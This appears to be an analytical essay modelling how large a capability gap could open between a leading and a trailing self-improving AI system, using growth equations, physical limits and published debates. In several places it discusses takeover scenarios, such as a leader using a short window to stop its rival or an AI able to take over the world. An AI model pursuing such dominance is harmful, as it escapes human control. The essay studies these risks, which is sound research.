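The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the method and on how much of the development process they cover. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research inputs triple, the return to research is 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold drops from 15% to about 7% per point, so the same 9% would be enough. A faster rise in research inputs would raise the threshold, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

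The futurist Ramez Naam is more pessimistic about the feedback. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

Naam links his chart of the loop's strength to a model from the Elasticity Institute, where Cunningham and colleagues also work, so his figure is probably not independent evidence. On their 15% threshold, his figure would correspond to a gain of only 1.5% to 3% per point, or a total productivity gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times over the same 16 points, which is close to the 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey. The disagreement between "almost twice as strong" and "5 to 10 times as strong" may therefore be about how much AI actually speeds up researchers. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that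 better data are needed.

Even if r passes 1, it may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of its software that are easy to test, then is slowed by the parts that are not. During a spurt, the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's would grow. Once the leader slowed, the follower would go through the same spurt one lag later and close much of the gap. The acceleration may also be confined to narrow skills such as optimising code, in which case the gap could be large in algorithmic efficiency but small in broader abilities.

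### Generation time

All these estimates treat improvement as continuous. To allow for separate rounds, Ord distinguishes how much a round adds from how long it takes (the generation time). Let T_n be the duration of round n and ΔA_n the capability it adds. His theorem is that capability reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

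If the durations of the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds, each with a finite gain, fit in before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains add up to a finite amount, capability never rises by more than that amount, however many rounds there are. If the durations add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and capability passes every level by then.

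Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. If the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their durations add up to infinity, so there is no asymptote, even if every round multiplies capability by an enormous and growing factor. If the durations shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, there is an asymptote, even if the capability each round adds shrinks as 1/n. Whether there is an asymptote therefore depends mostly on how fast the rounds get shorter.

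If every round of self-improvement takes at least some minimum time, infinitely many rounds take infinite time, so there is no asymptote, though growth can still be faster than exponential. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects such short feedback loops to run out of improvements quickly unless the underlying model also changes. Developing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

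Forethought is more hopeful about shortening the rounds. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer can finish in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable system. In a variant of its simulations where training time has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changes. But this variant leaves out a minimum training time, which matters most for the gap.

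### How many rounds ahead

Consider two systems that go through the same rounds, the follower one lag τ behind. While the leader is ahead by τ in time, it is ahead by about τ/T in rounds, where T is the current generation time. If no round is shorter than T_min and none multiplies capability by more than m, then

$$\frac{A_L}{A_F} \le m^{\lceil \tau/T_{\min} \rceil}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This follows from counting how many rounds the leader can finish within one lag.

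An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord discusses, shows how much the minimum length of a round matters. Each round doubles the speed of the computers on which the AI researchers run, so the next round takes half as long. The first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and if the rounds kept shrinking, speed would approach infinity at four years. If the follower lags by one month, the leader is at first only a small fraction of a round ahead. If the rounds stop shrinking at one month, the leader is at most one round ahead, and so at most twice as fast. If they stop at ten days, the limit is three rounds, or a factor of 8. If they stop at three days, the leader gets ten rounds ahead, a factor of about 1,000.

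In January 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge put a similar condition in terms of doubling time: a leader pulls far ahead only if capability doubles in much less time than the lag. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, so under steady growth the doubling time has to be below about 30% of the lag. With a lag of four months, that is 37 days.

Millidge estimates that training a new model takes three to six months. Assuming a lag of four months, the leader is 0.7 to 1.3 rounds ahead. Models come in whole versions, so with six-month rounds the leader is one version ahead two thirds of the time and level with the follower the rest. With three-month rounds, it is one version ahead two thirds of the time and two versions ahead the rest. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a six-month round multiplies capability by 3.2 and a three-month round by 1.8. The largest ratio between the two systems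 is 3.2 in both cases, well below ten.

The number of rounds separating the two systems limits the capability gap only if the gain per round is also limited. For this reason, Ord warns against confusing generation time with doubling time. A three-month round that improves capability tenfold has a doubling time of 27 days, and a leader two such rounds ahead is 100 times as capable. Developers can also improve a model between training runs, through further fine-tuning or better tools, which adds shorter rounds to the long ones.

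Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, but warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion will or won't reach an asymptote, because the outcome depends on the growth law at every later level. The gap is easier to monitor, because if two systems are four months apart on the same path, the gap exceeds tenfold only if the leader has improved more than tenfold in the last four months.

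## What a physical ceiling does to the gap

No real system can improve forever, so the growth laws of the last two sections must break down at some point. The bound derived earlier, the ceiling divided by the follower's starting capability, assumes nothing about the ceiling except its height. If both systems obey the same law and share the same ceiling, we can calculate how large the ratio gets and how long it stays large. As before, the worked examples are illustrations derived from the equations, not published findings.

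Under a physical ceiling, two systems that follow the same law still trace the same path, with the follower one lag behind, so the follower reaches every level the leader reaches. Once the leader has almost no room left to improve, the ratio of its capability to the follower's must fall back towards 1.

### Exponential growth with a ceiling

The standard equation for exponential growth that runs out of room is the logistic one,

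$$\frac{dA}{dt} = gA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

where g is a constant rate. Far below the ceiling the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. At half the ceiling the percentage growth rate is half what it was, and at K growth stops. Since the percentage rate falls as capability rises, the ratio narrows from the first day.

The solution is simplest in terms of A/(K − A), a system's capability divided by the room it has left. This quantity grows exponentially for both systems, so the leader's value is always the same multiple of the follower's. With K = 1,000 and starts of 1.01 and 1.00, the multiple is 1.01, which gives

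$$\frac{A_L}{A_F} = 1.01 \times \frac{K - A_L}{K - A_F}$$

The ratio between the two systems' capabilities starts at 1.01 and falls throughout. The difference starts at 0.01, peaks near 2.5 as the systems pass 500, and then shrinks toward zero. The ratio at the peak is 1.005. If both systems begin by doubling every year, the difference grows for ten years and takes another ten to shrink back to 0.01, while the lag stays at about five days.

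### Accelerating growth with a ceiling

Now give the r = 2 law the same kind of ceiling:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^2\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

The percentage growth rate is A(1 − A/K), which rises until a system reaches half the ceiling and falls after that. The ratio should therefore widen and then narrow. There is no simple formula for A, but integrating the equation gives an implicit solution,

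$$-\frac{1}{A} + \frac{1}{K}\ln\frac{A}{K-A} = t + \text{constant}$$

The left-hand side rises by exactly the elapsed time, so its increase from the start is the time a system takes to reach any given level. The leader's value always exceeds the follower's by the lag τ, which is 0.0099 years, or 3.6 days, for starting levels of 1.01 and 1.00.

The ratio peaks when both systems are growing by the same percentage. That happens when A_L + A_F = K, with the leader as far below the ceiling as the follower is above zero. Putting this into the solution gives an equation for the peak ratio R:

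$$R - \frac{1}{R} + 2\ln R = K\tau$$

For K = 1,000, the right-hand side is 9.9 and R is about 6.4. For K = 1,000,000, it is 9,901 and R is about 9,900.

| Ceiling | Moment | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Start | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | Leader at a tenth of the ceiling | 100 | 52 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | Peak ratio | 864 | 136 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | Follower at half the ceiling | 999.9 | 500 | 2.0 |
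| 1,000,000 | Start | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 1,000,000 | Leader at a tenth of the ceiling | 100,000 | 101 | 990 |
| 1,000,000 | Peak ratio | 999,899 | 101 | 9,900 |
| 1,000,000 | Follower at half the ceiling | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 2.0 |

Both runs take about a year. Under the higher ceiling, the leader is more than ten times as capable as the follower for about four days, or 1% of the run. Most of that time is due to the lag, since the leader finishes its climb 3.6 days before the follower. A still higher ceiling would increase the peak gap but barely lengthen this period, because its length depends mainly on the lag. The gap is temporary only if the leader does nothing to stop the follower during those four days, which is an assumption built into these equations.

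Setting R = 10 in the equation for R makes the left-hand side 14.5, so Kτ must stay below 14.5 for the systems to remain within a factor of ten. With a 1% lead, the ceiling must be below about 1,460 times the follower's starting capability. With a 0.1% lead, the limit is about 14,500 times. Each tenfold cut in the lead allows one more order of magnitude of growth, as it did without a ceiling.

These thresholds depend on how growth slows near the top. Ord suggests damping a law f(A) by subtracting f(A)²/K, which for f = A² means that growth stops at the square root of K. If K is a million, the plateau is again 1,000, but growth slows later and more abruptly, and the peak ratio is 8.8 instead of 6.4. If growth doesn't slow until it stops at 1,000, the ratio reaches 10.9. With the same lead and headroom, the peak ratio can therefore be above or below ten, and nobody knows which form of slowdown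 is right for AI.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives the same rise and fall from a different model. In this model, progress gets harder at a relative rate of c/(X − x), where x is present capability, X is the effective limit and c is a constant. Small differences in capability grow as long as h, the gain from AI's own contribution to research, exceeds this rate, which is the case while the distance to the limit is greater than c/h. As capability approaches the limit, the rate goes to infinity while h stays bounded, so the differences must eventually stop growing.

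According to the paper, the ceiling X is specific to a research paradigm, and a major scientific or architectural advance could raise it. If an advance becomes available to both systems after they have been at the old ceiling for a while, they restart almost exactly level. In the r = 2 example with K = 1,000, a month at the ceiling is enough to erase any measurable lead. But if each system has to find the advance for itself, the first to find it starts improving again while the other is still at the old ceiling.

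### How much headroom there is

The best-defined ceiling is on the energy efficiency of computer chips. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This minimum, called Landauer's limit, follows from the second law of thermodynamics, and Takahashi puts it at 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The limit applies to computation because ordinary arithmetic discards information. When an adder turns 3 and 5 into 8, the inputs can't be recovered from the output, since 2 and 6 also give 8.

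Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how far today's chips are from the limit. One joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures. A basic arithmetic step on 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it erases at least 8, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to cover intermediate steps. The limit is therefore about 3 × 10¹⁹ steps per joule. Today's chips manage about 10¹³, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement in energy efficiency. The note cites an Epoch AI estimate that the current way of making chips can deliver only a factor of about 200 of this.

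Takahashi's comparison makes the remaining room for improvement look smaller. He puts the energy of a single switching event in a modern computer at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, only three or four orders of magnitude above the limit. This is compatible with the figure of 10¹³ steps per joule, because each of those arithmetic steps uses as much energy as 10,000 switching events. Much of the room for improvement would then lie in reducing how many switching events a calculation needs and how far data travel, with less in improving the switches themselves.

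Landauer's limit covers only operations that lose information, so the ceiling could be considerably higher for computers that avoid them. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy per step than the limit allows for ordinary arithmetic. Takahashi mentions quantum computing and DNA computing as candidates, but it is uncertain when such machines would be available. The estimate of 6.5 orders of magnitude is therefore for conventional chips.

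Forethought's estimates for the other two sources of effective compute have weaker support. For software, Forethought starts from the 10²⁴ arithmetic steps that a human brain might perform in a lifetime of learning. It assumes that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹ steps to train, so matching the brain's efficiency would increase effective compute by 5 orders of magnitude. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might add another 4 to 10, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12.

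The limit on chip production can be estimated from the electricity available to run the chips. AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity supply. That share could rise 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could increase the total supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would allow a 300,000-fold increase, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the energy the sun emits would add another nine orders of magnitude.

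| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 18 |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| Chip production with all solar energy | 9 more | 32 |

These figures set aside regulation and other human obstacles. Forethought's later simulations of a software intelligence explosion use a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude for software, counted from the point when AI fully automates AI research. In a LessWrong reply, one of the Forethought authors called the estimates of these limits "especially speculative" and agreed that the real uncertainty was much wider. The estimates came from asking various people how far efficiency could go beyond the brain's and then having others review the guesses.

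For the gap, this uncertainty matters a great deal at some growth exponents and hardly at all at others. If a follower starts at 1, a leader starts at 1.01, and both obey the power law dA/dt = kA^r right up to the ceiling, the largest ratio is

$$\left[1 + \left(1 - 1.01^{\,1-r}\right)K^{\,r-1}\right]^{\frac{1}{r-1}}$$

Here are the results for Forethought's median exponent of 1.05, for its most explosive value of 1.43, and for 1.1:

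| Headroom (orders of magnitude) | r = 1.05 | r = 1.1 | r = 1.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 9.4 |
| 12 | 1.04 | 1.17 | 3 million |
| 16 | 1.06 | 1.5 | 30 billion |
| 32 | 1.5 | 13,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ |

At the median exponent, a 1% lead grows to at most 50%, even if the two systems use all the energy of the sun. At an exponent of 1.43, the ratio stays just within ten if the headroom is at the low end of the software range, but it can reach millions at the midpoint. The exponent is therefore still the more important unknown, and the ceiling alone keeps the gap small only if there is little headroom or the exponent is close to 1. A gradual slowdown near the ceiling would lower all these gaps. The last row is the most doubtful because it includes hardware, while the exponents come from estimates for software alone.

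Individual parts of a system can have much lower ceilings than the whole. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chip. If kernels already run at 50% of the hardware's maximum, perfect ones would only double the output. An unimproved part can have the same effect on the rest. When the computing costs of two necessary processes add up, overall efficiency A depends on their separate efficiencies as

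$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If two processes each account for half the total cost and AI makes one of them infinitely efficient, A only doubles. A leader that finished this improvement before its rival started would be ahead by a factor of two, however fast the improvement was. Larger gaps require progress on many parts at once, or on parts with a lot of room to improve, such as training algorithms, which have already improved by orders of magnitude.

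### Limits on speed

A system may reach a limit on how fast it can improve long before it reaches a limit on how capable it can be. Ord distinguishes a cap on the percentage growth rate, which turns accelerating growth into exponential growth, from a cap on the absolute gain per year, which makes growth linear. The two caps have quite different effects on the ratio between the two systems' capabilities.

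If both systems have the same cap on percentage growth, the ratio of their capabilities stops changing once both reach it, as in the earlier case of growth that speeds up and then levels off. Under the r = 2 law without a ceiling, a 1% lead grows to a factor of 2.7 and stays there if neither system can grow at a rate of more than 100 times its capability per year.

Suppose instead that neither system can gain more than 10,000 units a year. The leader hits this cap first, when it is at 100 units and the follower is at 50. The ratio between them peaks at 2.2 and then starts to fall. Once both are growing at the capped rate, the leader stays 99 units ahead. A year later the ratio has fallen to 1.01, and it continues towards 1.

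Ord thinks a minimum generation time is a likely cause of such caps. Once generations can't get any shorter, the ratio between the two systems' capabilities stays constant if each generation adds a fixed proportion, and falls toward 1 if each adds a fixed amount.

Data centres also impose limits that engineers can measure. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* derives a cap on the rate of improvement from electrical power, cooling and bandwidth, in three steps:

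1. Start with the power that a facility draws and subtract electrical losses, the share used for cooling, and power that the chips waste.
2. Divide what remains by Landauer's kT ln 2 to get the largest number of bits the facility can erase per second.
3. Compare this with the bits per second that its memory and its input and output connections can carry, take the smallest of the three, and multiply by the capability gained per bit.

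If the result is φ, capability (I) can grow no faster than Φ(I) × φ, where Φ describes how strongly existing capability contributes to further gains.

Suppose a 100-megawatt facility spends a fifth of its power on cooling, loses a tenth of the rest in conversion, and puts half of what is left into useful switching. That leaves 36 megawatts, enough for about 10²⁸ bit erasures a second at room temperature. The practical limit would come from memory bandwidth, because 100,000 chips that each read 8 terabytes a second handle only about 6 × 10¹⁸ bits a second, far below the thermodynamic part of the cap. The capability gained per bit is the hardest number to supply, and a better algorithm could raise it.

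The gap between two systems could grow without bound even if neither can reach infinite capability by a fixed date. The framework rules out infinite capability by a fixed date if φ is finite and Φ grows at most about linearly, though capability can still rise without end. The ratio between two systems with equal facilities would stay constant if both ran at the cap and Φ were exactly proportional to effective compute. But the paper measures capability by the logarithm of how far a system's errors have fallen. If that measure rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, a linear Φ permits the A log A law, under which the ratio grows without bound.

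Physical experiments also cause delays. Takahashi points out that every physical process has its own characteristic time, and that a system has to wait for test results before it can exploit new physics in its hardware. Simulating the physics instead usually takes longer than real time, because the simulation has to work at a finer level than the process being simulated.

More intelligent agents kept an advantage in a simulation even though all agents had to wait for test results. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that search for useful hypotheses by testing them one at a time. Intelligence in this model is the probability that an agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. Agents with a probability of 0.9 finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as agents with 0.1, across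 six scenarios that varied the length of tests, the share of useless hypotheses and other obstacles.

Slow tests did not narrow that range. The advantage was 8.6-fold with quick digital tests and 8.9-fold with physical tests that took 100 times as long. The upper limit of nine comes from how intelligence is defined in the model. When almost every hypothesis is useless, random picks almost never succeed, so the two agents succeed in proportion to the probabilities that define their intelligence, 0.9 and 0.1. In the model, test times and each agent's intelligence are also fixed, and the agents don't race each other. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster. Because intelligence is fixed, the simulation leaves out the kind of feedback that widens a small lead, so it can't show that self-improving systems would stay within a factor of nine.

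The slow tests stretched the total time about 95-fold for both agents and left the ratio of their times almost unchanged. Slowing a shared growth law by a constant factor has the same effect on two self-improving systems. The ratio at each level of capability stays the same, and the lag lengthens in proportion. In the example with a ceiling of one million, a 95-fold slowdown would leave the peak ratio at 9,900 but extend the time the ratio spends above tenfold from four days to more than a year.

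### Unequal ceilings

Everything so far gives the two systems the same ceiling. If their ceilings differ and each system eventually reaches its own, the ratio ends at

$$\frac{K_L}{K_F}$$

and stays there. The starting capabilities drop out altogether, and so does the growth law. A leader whose ceiling is 20 times the follower's ends up 20 times as capable, even if growth was never faster than exponential.

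The system that started behind may have the higher ceiling. In the logistic example, if the leader's ceiling stays at 1,000 and the follower's is raised to 1,100, the follower catches up when both are at about 100. This takes a little under seven years if they began by doubling every year, and the follower ends up 10% ahead.

There are reasons to expect even nearly identical systems to have unequal ceilings. Ord lists limitations inherent in the AI that begins the process as one possible ceiling, and asks whether all intelligence explosions must end at the same level. A system might also stop improving well before it reaches an optimal design because its size or complexity causes problems. Two systems could run into these problems at different capability levels because of early design choices that didn't affect their capability at the time.

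A ceiling can also depend on what a system has access to. On Forethought's figures, a developer confined to current chipmaking methods can improve energy efficiency about 200-fold, while one that reaches Landauer's limit can improve it about 3 million-fold, so the ratio between their ceilings is about 15,000. Access to energy could separate the ceilings further, because all the sun's output would support about a billion times as much computing as solar power on Earth. In its essay on competing countries, Forethought suggests that a country could lock in its dominance by grabbing resources in space. The gap would last as long as the other side could neither copy the technology nor get a share of the energy.

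## Small differences that let one system pull far ahead

Two organisations working separately are unlikely to have exactly the same growth law. One might have slightly faster training runs, or lose slightly less of its researchers' time to duplicated work. Unlike a one-time head start, such an advantage applies to every round of improvement. Suppose the two systems share a ceiling and don't affect each other, but their growth laws differ slightly. The calculations are again elementary derivations, not published results.

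### Unequal growth rates

Start both systems at the same capability A₀. The leader is now simply the one that grows faster, exponentially at a rate g_L, while the follower grows at a lower rate g_F. Before any ceiling, the ratio between them is

$$\frac{A_L(t)}{A_F(t)} = e^{(g_L-g_F)t}$$

which itself grows exponentially. If the leader doubles every year and the follower every 15 months, the leader is twice as capable after five years and four times as capable after ten. The lag grows too. The follower takes 25% longer to reach any given level, so it is always behind by a quarter of the leader's running time.

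Now suppose that growth stays exponential until the leader hits a shared ceiling K and stops. The leader needs a time of ln(K/A₀)/g_L to get there. After that only the follower improves, so the ratio is largest at the moment the leader arrives:

$$\text{largest ratio} = \left(\frac{K}{A_0}\right)^{1-g_F/g_L}$$

In orders of magnitude, this becomes

$$\text{largest gap} = \text{headroom} \times \left(1-\frac{g_F}{g_L}\right)$$

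The bracket is the follower's shortfall, the fraction by which its growth rate falls below the leader's.

| Shortfall | Headroom needed for a tenfold gap | Largest ratio with 6 orders of headroom | Largest ratio with 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| 20% | 5 | 16 | 250 |
| 50% | 2 | 1,000 | 1 million |

The two systems stay within a factor of ten if the headroom, in orders of magnitude, times the follower's fractional shortfall in growth rate is at most 1. A head start lowers this limit, but a 1% lead lowers it by only 0.004. With 12 orders of magnitude of headroom, Forethought's midpoint for software, the follower's growth rate has to be at least 92% of the leader's.

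That condition is hard to meet. If both systems gain the same factor per round, but the follower's rounds take 105 days instead of 100, its growth rate is already about 5% lower than the leader's. If the rounds are equally long, but each one doubles the leader's capability and multiplies the follower's by 1.9, the follower's growth rate is 7% lower. Twelve orders of magnitude is about 40 doublings, and two organisations that never copied from each other would have trouble matching each other's pace that closely for so long.

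In the 15-month example with six orders of magnitude of headroom, the ratio exceeds ten from about year 17 to year 21 and peaks at 16. Speeding up both systems equally would shorten that period but leave the peak unchanged, as it does when the systems follow identical laws.

The gap between the systems grows largest if growth stops abruptly at the ceiling. If one system's growth rate is 20% lower and both have five orders of magnitude of room to grow, the leader's capability peaks at ten times the other's with an abrupt stop, but at about 6.3 times if growth slows gradually, as in the logistic equation.

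### Unequal exponents

A difference in the growth exponent r is harder to detect and can have much larger effects. Suppose both systems start at 1 with k = 1, so they have the same capability and the same growth rate on the first day. The leader's exponent is 1.1 and the follower's is 0.9. Their paths are

$$A_L=\left(1-\tfrac{t}{10}\right)^{-10}, \qquad A_F=\left(1+\tfrac{t}{10}\right)^{10}$$

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
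|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.87 | 2.59 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 58 | 18 |
| 8 | 9.8 million | 357 | 27,000 |

If the systems begin by doubling every year, one unit of time is about 17 months, so the leader is only 10% ahead after almost a year and a half.

To identify the exponents at that point, an observer would have to see that the leader's growth is speeding up and the follower's is slowing down. The leader grows by 67% in the first half of the period and 72% in the second, while the follower grows by 63% and then 59%. But overestimating the leader's capability at the halfway point by just 1.4% would make its growth look steady, and underestimating the follower's by a similar amount would do the same. Nobody can measure effective compute nearly that accurately, given how far estimates of algorithmic progress alone diverge.

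The ratio reaches ten when the leader has improved about 420-fold. When both systems had an exponent of 1.1 and one started 1% ahead, the leader had to improve by 24 orders of magnitude to reach the same ratio. A small difference in exponents therefore lets one system pull far ahead after much less improvement than a small head start does.

Ord notes that economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case because r is unlikely to be exactly 1. If the true values are close to 1, two similar systems could easily end up on opposite sides of it. The difference could come from how well each organisation coordinates its AI researchers. Forethought's median exponent of 1.05 is based on a λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, of 0.6. If a rival loses more to duplicated work and its λ is 0.5, its exponent is 1.00. If the two systems start at the same level and growth rate, the leader will be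 ten times ahead when it has improved about 34,000-fold, which is well within the range Forethought gives for software.

The last row of the table is the least realistic. *From AGI to ASI* points out that friction and boundary conditions usually slow growth in finite natural systems long before they approach a singularity. If the leader slowed sharply at about 1,000, the gap would peak near 18, which is still more than ten, instead of reaching the thousands.

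*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives a further reason why early data may reveal little. In its model, small leads grow if ρ, the ratio of AI feedback to rising difficulty, is above 1 and fade if it is below 1, but near 1 they do either very slowly. In slightly different notation, the rate is about

$$\frac{q(\rho-1)}{1+q\rho d}$$

where q is the rate at which rising difficulty alone would reduce research productivity, and d is the delay before an improvement helps to build the next system. If productivity would otherwise halve every year and the delay is six months, a small lead takes about 14 years to double at ρ = 1.1 and about 13 years to halve at ρ = 0.9. More researchers or computers can speed this up, but only to a limit of ln(ρ)/d. At ρ = 1.1 and a six-month delay, a lead can't double in less than about three and a half years unless the development cycle itself gets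 shorter.

### Thresholds

A small difference could also produce a large gap suddenly rather than gradually, if it carries one system past a threshold before the other. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why the AI in the book's scenario has no equal. They compare AI development to a nuclear chain reaction, which peters out if each neutron produces 0.98 new neutrons on average but explodes if each produces 1.02. They also point out that chimpanzee and human brains are similar in some sense, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. They guess that at least one such threshold lies between today's AI and AI that can develop its own technologies. They add that ChatGPT was basically alone in its class at release, even though other companies had somewhat similar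 systems.

They don't claim to know this. They accept that many companies might improve their systems in lockstep, though that isn't their best guess. Their own example also partly supports the other side, since they say other companies later caught up with ChatGPT.

The neutron example is limited as evidence that small differences let one AI system pull far ahead. The explosive reaction is only 4% ahead of the other after one generation and takes 58 generations to get ten times ahead. A chain reaction completes that many generations in a fraction of a second, but AI systems that take three months per generation would need more than 14 years. The other reaction's multiplication factor also stays at 0.98, whereas a trailing AI system keeps improving and may cross the same threshold soon after the leader.

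If the two systems follow the same growth law, the follower crosses the threshold exactly one lag after the leader. For the pair that doubles every year with a 1% lead, that lag is about five days. Even if crossing the threshold instantly made a system 100 times as capable, the leader would be 100 times ahead for only those five days. The threshold argument therefore holds only if either the leader uses that time to stop the follower, or crossing the threshold requires an idea that the follower doesn't have and may not find for years.

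*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a series that maps disagreements about AI risk, calls such ideas "missing gears". In its example, a project 99% of the way to a working computer emulation of a human brain presumably has far less than 99% of the brain's abilities. A missing gear can also let a system use hardware that already exists. If developers own far more computing power than their existing software can use well, the first system with the right software can expand onto it at once.

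The size of the jump also depends on how many breakthroughs are left. If capability can still grow by six orders of magnitude through three equal breakthroughs, a system one breakthrough ahead is 100 times as capable as its rival. With six breakthroughs, it is ten times as capable, and with 60, only 26% more capable. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* classes fewer than ten remaining breakthroughs as few and ten to 100 as an intermediate number, but it has no settled definition of a breakthrough.

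### The case for close competitors

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2018 essay that weaker versions of a powerful AI system would come first and would already be very useful. For instance, AI that is mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this essay at length.

The main example for Yudkowsky's side is the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano answers that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for general usefulness, while AI developers are trying to make their systems as useful as possible. He argues that if general intelligence is so valuable, developers will build it in as soon as they can, and its first version will be weak. Yudkowsky replies that the existence of humans shows a small change to a chimpanzee-like design can produce a huge gain, whatever evolution was selecting for.

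He also thinks that Christiano's premise can be true without supporting the conclusion. An almost critical nuclear pile existed before the first critical one, but only an hour before. A precursor with 95% of the technology may also have almost none of the effect. He asks where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value.

Christiano's economic argument is more relevant to the gap between two AI systems. He argues that if some amount of money can buy an AI system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth spending half as much on one that could merely transform it. The profits from such a system would attract rivals. AlphaZero, the game-playing program from Google's DeepMind, could leap ahead partly because hardly anyone had spent much money on the problem. To leap ahead in the same way, a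 developer of powerful general AI would have to outdo an industry that Christiano forecasts will already have invested trillions of dollars.

I find this persuasive as an argument that the lag will be short, but it doesn't show that the capability ratio will be small. Christiano himself suggests that once AI has doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. If the times kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into a year. A rival six months behind would have finished only the first by the end of that year, so the leader would pull away without limit even though progress was smooth throughout.

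*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* lists Christiano as expecting both an intelligence explosion and many comparably powerful systems. These are hard to reconcile if the systems develop in isolation, unless the lag between them is tiny or growth levels off early. They are much easier to reconcile if the systems learn from each other.

Hanson disputes the idea of large jumps more directly. He agrees that one team could get far ahead if it found a big enough "lump" of progress, but says that research on innovation consistently finds most of the value in many small steps. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that played better because it discarded human knowledge of the game. Hanson replies that one large gain shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how common such gains are, just as one large earthquake shouldn't change estimates of how common large earthquakes are, though two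 in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson also proposes using citations to test whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy. If you divide each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year, the distribution looks nearly the same in most disciplines. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, he would expect its citations to be unusually concentrated on a few papers, and he predicts that they aren't. The idea is good, but the test is weak because, as Hanson concedes, citations might reflect a paper's rank within its field instead of the size of its advance, and then every field would look equally lumpy.

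A reader of his post raised a different problem, which is that small steps in research can still produce a large jump in capability. Many small improvements went into the first atomic bomb, and none of them alone affected the yield, which went from zero to 22 kilotons once they were all in place.

Hanson's general view of AI has held up less well. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. His argument about innovation doesn't depend on that date, but it does assume that AI is like other technologies, which Yudkowsky denies.

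### Chance

Two systems that start out identical and follow the same growth law still won't stay exactly level, because research involves luck. A training run may fail, or one team may try the right idea a month before the other. Suppose both systems have the same average growth rate, and each year luck adds a random amount, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to the logarithm of each system's capability.

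If the shocks are independent from year to year, their variances add up, so each system's luck has a variance of σ²t after t years. If the two systems' shocks are also independent of each other, the logarithm of the ratio between them has twice that variance. Its standard deviation is therefore

$$\sigma\sqrt{2t}$$

On average neither system is ahead, but the spread grows without limit.

For example, if σ = 0.3, a system ends up 35% more capable than expected in a typical lucky year and 26% less capable in a typical unlucky one. After ten years, the standard deviation of the log ratio is 1.34, which corresponds to a ratio of 3.8. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the chance that one system is more than ten times as capable as the other is 9% after ten years and 39% after 40 years. The chance that the gap exceeds tenfold at some point within the first ten years is higher, at about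 17%.

The value of σ is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The standard deviation reaches a factor of ten after 265 years at σ = 0.1, after about 30 years at σ = 0.3, and in under three years at σ = 1.

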